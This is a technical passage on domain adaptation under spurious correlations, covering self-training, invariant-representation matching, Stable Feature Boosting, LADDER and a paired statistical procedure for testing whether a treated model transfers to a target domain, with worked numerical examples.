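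*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that, under certain causal assumptions, source data alone can narrow down the best prediction rule for the target but not determine it. Their method therefore trains a model against the worst target distribution that remains plausible. On coloured digits with the link between colour and label reversed, they report 76% accuracy, compared with about 10% for empirical risk minimisation, invariant risk minimisation and four other methods. A developer who has some inputs from the target can narrow the possibilities further.

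### Self-training on unlabelled target data

*Self-training* continues to train a model on unlabelled examples, using the model's own predictions as a guide. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, analyse a form called entropy minimisation, which makes the model's predictions more confident. They consider a linear classifier with weights $w_1$ on reliable features $x_1$ and $w_2$ on spurious features $x_2$. Its score is positive for one label and negative for the other, and a score further from zero means more confidence. Starting from a classifier trained on the source, the method minimises

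$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(-|w_1^\top x_1 + w_2^\top x_2|\big)\big]$$

over the target inputs, while keeping the total length of the weights fixed.

This formula does not identify the spurious features. They can still lose their weight, because in the target they are unrelated to the label and only add noise to the score. In the constructed example below, the spurious feature adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability.

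| Score from the reliable features | Loss without the spurious feature | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.368 |

When the reliable features already produce a confident prediction, the noise increases the loss, so training reduces the weight on the spurious feature. When they produce a score near zero, the noise moves the score away from zero and lowers the loss, so training increases that weight. The net change in the weight depends on which kind of example has more influence.

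Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious features shrinks towards zero under three main assumptions:

- In the target, the spurious features are independent of both the label and the reliable features, and follow a normal distribution.
- The reliable features form well-separated clusters that are neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The source classifier is already fairly accurate in the target and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious features.

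The second assumption excludes a case in which the model's predictions are extremely confident on most examples and very uncertain on a few. The confident examples then have almost no effect on training, and the uncertain ones make the model rely more on the spurious feature.

### How much the starting classifier matters

Chen and colleagues tested the method on neural networks. In the CelebA source data, the label was gender, and hair colour always matched it. In the digit data, ink colour was spuriously correlated with the label. Neither correlation held in the target.

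| Task | Target accuracy before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, colour matches label in 95% of source pictures | 82% | 91% |
| Low or high digits | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, colour matches label in 97% of source pictures | 72% | 67% |

A slightly stronger link in the source turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. The stronger link produced a worse starting classifier, and self-training then reinforced its mistakes. Without target labels, a developer may not know which case applies.

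For the low and high digits, Chen and colleagues also checked whether self-training made the network rely less on colour. They recorded the network's scores as they varied the colour of each test picture independently of its shape. For 9,251 of 10,000 pictures, the scores varied less with colour after self-training, and their average moved further from zero without changing sign. This pattern agrees with the theory, but it was less common among the errors that self-training corrected (271 of 349).

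The first assumption matters too. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) tests a network trained by ERM on coloured digits and then retrained on its own predicted labels in the target. Retraining lowered accuracy from 7.6% to 0.0% when colour always indicated the wrong label in the target, and raised it from 97.5% to 100% when colour always indicated the right one. In both cases, retraining made the network rely almost completely on colour. When colour was unrelated to the label, as the theorem requires, the starting classifier was barely better than chance, and accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.1%.

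### Matching the source and target representations

Another approach removes whatever distinguishes the source from the target. The network learns a representation with the same distribution in both domains, and a classifier trained on source labels uses it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a simple example in which this approach fails.

Suppose each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 for inputs above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for inputs below 1.5. All other labels are 0. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain.

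Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so their input distributions match exactly. But the label is 1 for inputs above 0.5 in the source and for inputs below 0.5 in the target. Any prediction for a given input is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's two error rates always add up to 100%, so one with no source errors gets every target case wrong.

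Replacing each target input $x$ with $2 - x$ would have worked. This transformation also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, and it puts label 1 above 0.5 in both domains. The two transformations match the distributions equally well and allow the same source accuracy, so only target labels, or knowledge of how the domains are related, can show which one is right.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching must cause errors when the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. The reason is easy to see with two labels. A classifier on a perfectly matched representation predicts "cow" equally often in both domains. If cows make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40 percentage points. (The general bound that Zhao and colleagues prove gives only about 7 points here, and they note that it is not always the tightest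 possible.)

They then used adversarial training to teach networks to match pairs of digit collections. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. A developer without target labels could therefore not tell when to stop training. Label frequencies differed between the collections, as in the theory, but other differences may also have contributed to the decline.

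*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that discarding information can bring the domains closer together but can also add target error that the developer cannot observe.

### Relearning an unstable feature instead of removing it

A feature whose link with the label changes may still be useful once the model learns the new link. If colour indicates the wrong digit class 90% of the time in the target, a model that reverses its use of colour can be 90% accurate, while one that ignores colour and uses shape reaches only 75%. This is the main argument against removal, and *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes a way to use such features without target labels.

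The method, Stable Feature Boosting, has five steps:

1. Use several source environments to train a predictor on stable features, with a penalty such as the one from invariant risk minimisation. Learn a separate set of unstable features at the same time.
2. Calibrate the stable predictor, so that its scores can be used as probabilities.
3. Apply it to the unlabelled target examples and treat its scores as provisional labels.
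4. Train a new classifier to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
5. Correct the new classifier for errors in the provisional labels, then combine it with the stable predictor.

For the correction, let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the provisional label and $X_U$ the unstable features. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the probabilities that the provisional label is right when the true label is 0 and 1. Then

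$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so the stable predictor gives each digit a score of 0.75 or 0.25. If each provisional label is set to 1 with probability equal to that score, it is correct with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Suppose only 10% of red digits in the target have label 1. Their average provisional label is 0.40, which greatly understates the link between colour and label. The correction recovers the true value, $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.10$.

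When both labels are equally common, the last step multiplies the odds from the two predictors. For a red digit whose shape gives a score of 0.75, the odds are 3 from shape and 1/9 from colour. Their product is 1/3, or a probability of 0.25, so the final prediction is label 0.

### Why the errors must be unrelated

The correction assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent among examples with the same label. If shape is harder to recognise in red digits than in green ones, the provisional labels for red digits are less accurate than $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ imply. The method may then wrongly treat this loss of accuracy as a link between colour and the label.

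Without this assumption, unlabelled data may not determine the answer. In an example from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a stable and an unstable feature are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. In one possible target, the label is 1 only when both features are 1, and in another, it is 1 only when the stable feature is 1 and the unstable one is 0. Both targets have the same input distribution and the same link between the stable feature and the label, but when the stable feature is 1, the unstable feature predicts opposite labels in the two targets.

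### Results of relearning

The table shows how accuracy on coloured digits varies with the link between colour and label in the target. "Self-training" means retraining the whole network on its own predicted labels.

| Target digits whose colour agrees with the label | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | IRM, then self-training | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
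| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 43.5% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

When colour was informative in either direction, Stable Feature Boosting came close to the best possible accuracy of 90%. Self-training from a stable model did almost as well then, but lost about six points when colour was uninformative. The main advantage of Stable Feature Boosting, the more elaborate method, is therefore that it loses less accuracy when colour is uninformative.

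The method adapts the model without target labels, but the experiments used a labelled validation set from the target to choose the settings for initial training. This may explain why invariant risk minimisation scored about 70% in these experiments but about 10% on reversed colours in the results that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim cite. Someone without target labels might not obtain a good stable predictor to begin with.

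On PACS, adaptation raised accuracy by two to three points in each of the four domains. This shows that unlabelled target data can help with real pictures, but not which features the model relearned. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, ERM and invariant risk minimisation both scored 90.2% and Stable Feature Boosting scored 90.3%, so there was no sign that a more stable predictor had an advantage.

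### Choosing among source classifiers

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled target data without any retraining. Its method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source domain and records the distribution of that domain's "style", meaning properties such as habitat or lighting. For a new target, it measures how far the target's style is from each source domain's style and gives more weight to the classifiers from the closest domains.

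For example, if the two closest domains are at distances 1 and 2, their weights at the simplest setting are proportional to $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$, which gives 73% and 27%. Style affects only these weights, so the method does not use a forest background as direct evidence for a particular animal.

LADDER needs enough target inputs to estimate the target's style. It also assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. This assumption could fail for two hospitals that use the same scanners if their doctors diagnose the disease by different criteria, and the difference would not show in the images.

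The method also needs source domains close to the target. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, one part of the error shrinks as the number of source domains grows, but it shrinks slowly if style varies in many ways. With five dimensions of style, halving that part takes 32 times as many domains. Jiang and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than comparison methods on satellite images and camera-trap pictures.

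### What a few target labels can add

Target labels can show which parts of a source model still apply. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, each a digit from 0 to 9. Apart from random errors in 9% of cases, the label is the last digit of $X_1 - X_2$ in the source and of $X_3 - X_2$ in the target.

No set of inputs has the same relation to the label in both domains, so a method that looks for stable features would find none. But the subtraction is the same in both, so a developer who knows which inputs matter in each domain can learn subtraction from the source data and apply it to $X_3$ and $X_2$ without target data.

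A developer without this knowledge can try all six ordered pairs of inputs on labelled target cases. If the inputs are independent and every digit is equally common, the right pair matches 91% of the labels and no other pair matches more than 19%. Twenty labelled cases would almost always be enough to identify the right pair.

In the general result, the number of labelled target cases needed for a given error grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the target process, so doubling the steps takes about eight times as many cases. If no part of the source process matches the target process, source data may not help at all. The theory also covers only discrete variables without hidden common causes, so it does not directly apply to photographs. TOFU also learned from labelled target examples, and needed enough of them to train a new classifier.

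### A procedure for testing transfer

Labelled target cases are most useful when developers set some aside for testing and don't use them for training or for choosing settings. The following procedure tests one intervention in one target domain:

1. **Measure how often the factor occurs in the target.** This needs no labels. Include unfamiliar forms, such as another clinic's rulers. If none of 400 randomly chosen cases contains the factor, it probably occurs in fewer than 0.75% of all cases, and removing it can have little direct benefit.
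2. **Edit the factor in target cases and observe the predictions.** Do this for the treated and the untreated model, with edits of similar size elsewhere as a control. If the treated model reacts just as strongly, the intervention has not covered the form that the factor takes in the target.
3. **Compare both models on the same labelled target cases.** Count the errors that the treatment corrects and those it introduces, both overall and within each group. A model can pass the second step and still fail this one, for example if the factor was useful in the target.
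4. **Compare with the removal of an irrelevant factor.** Apply the same type of intervention, at a similar strength, to a property that should not matter. If accuracy rises as much, the gain probably comes from something else, such as additional training.
5. **Check other suspected factors.** Repeat the edits for a watermark or a chest drain, for example. If the treated model reacts more strongly to these than the untreated one, its reliance has moved, which may cause errors later even if accuracy has improved for now.

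For medical images, the third step is a form of external validation, like the tests at other hospitals, but it adds an untreated model for comparison.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 400 labelled pictures of cows and camels from the target domain. The untreated model classifies 300 correctly and gets 100 wrong. The treated model corrects 30 of those errors but makes 14 new ones.

| | Treated model right | Treated model wrong |
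|---|---|---|
| Untreated model right | 286 | 14 |
| Untreated model wrong | 30 | 70 |

With $n$ cases, $b$ corrected errors and $c$ introduced errors, the gain in accuracy is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{30-14}{400} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary between samples of this size, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{44-0.64}}{400} \approx 0.0165.$$

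An approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, is 0.8 to 7.2 points. The treatment therefore probably helps on pictures like these, but the gain could be very small.

Using the same pictures for both models makes the comparison more precise. If the developer had tested the models on two separate sets of 400 pictures and found the same accuracies, 75% and 79%, the interval would run from −1.8 to 9.8 points.

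Pairing can also reduce the number of pictures that need labels. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the developer could run both models on 400 unlabelled pictures and label only the 44 on which they differ. This gives the same estimate of the gain as labelling all 400, but it doesn't give the accuracy of either model.

The same calculation works for the self-training experiment with low and high digits, where Chen and colleagues report 349 corrected errors and 86 new ones among 10,000 test pictures. The gain is 2.6 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 3.0.

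An overall gain can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 40 of the 400 pictures show cows on snow, and the treatment corrects 2 errors among them and introduces 5. Accuracy in that group falls by 7.5 points, and a rough interval for the change runs from −20 to 5 points, which is consistent with serious harm or a modest benefit. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 260 pictures of cows on snow, if the models disagreed as often as in the first 40.

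The comparison with an irrelevant factor needs the same care. If removing an irrelevant factor corrects 24 errors and introduces 15, accuracy rises by 2.25 points, more than half the 4-point gain from the real treatment. To check whether the remaining 1.75 points could be due to chance, the developer must compare the two treated models directly by counting the pictures that only one of them gets right.

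The interval of 0.8 to 7.2 points covers only the uncertainty from sampling these pictures. It is too narrow if many of them come from the same camera or show the same animal, because they provide less information than 400 independent cases. It also applies only to these two trained models, and retraining both with different random seeds could change the gain.

The interval also does not cover later changes in the target. If the cows move to another pasture or someone replaces the cameras, the factors that cause errors and their links with the labels may change. The developer would then need new labelled pictures to test whether the treatment still helps.
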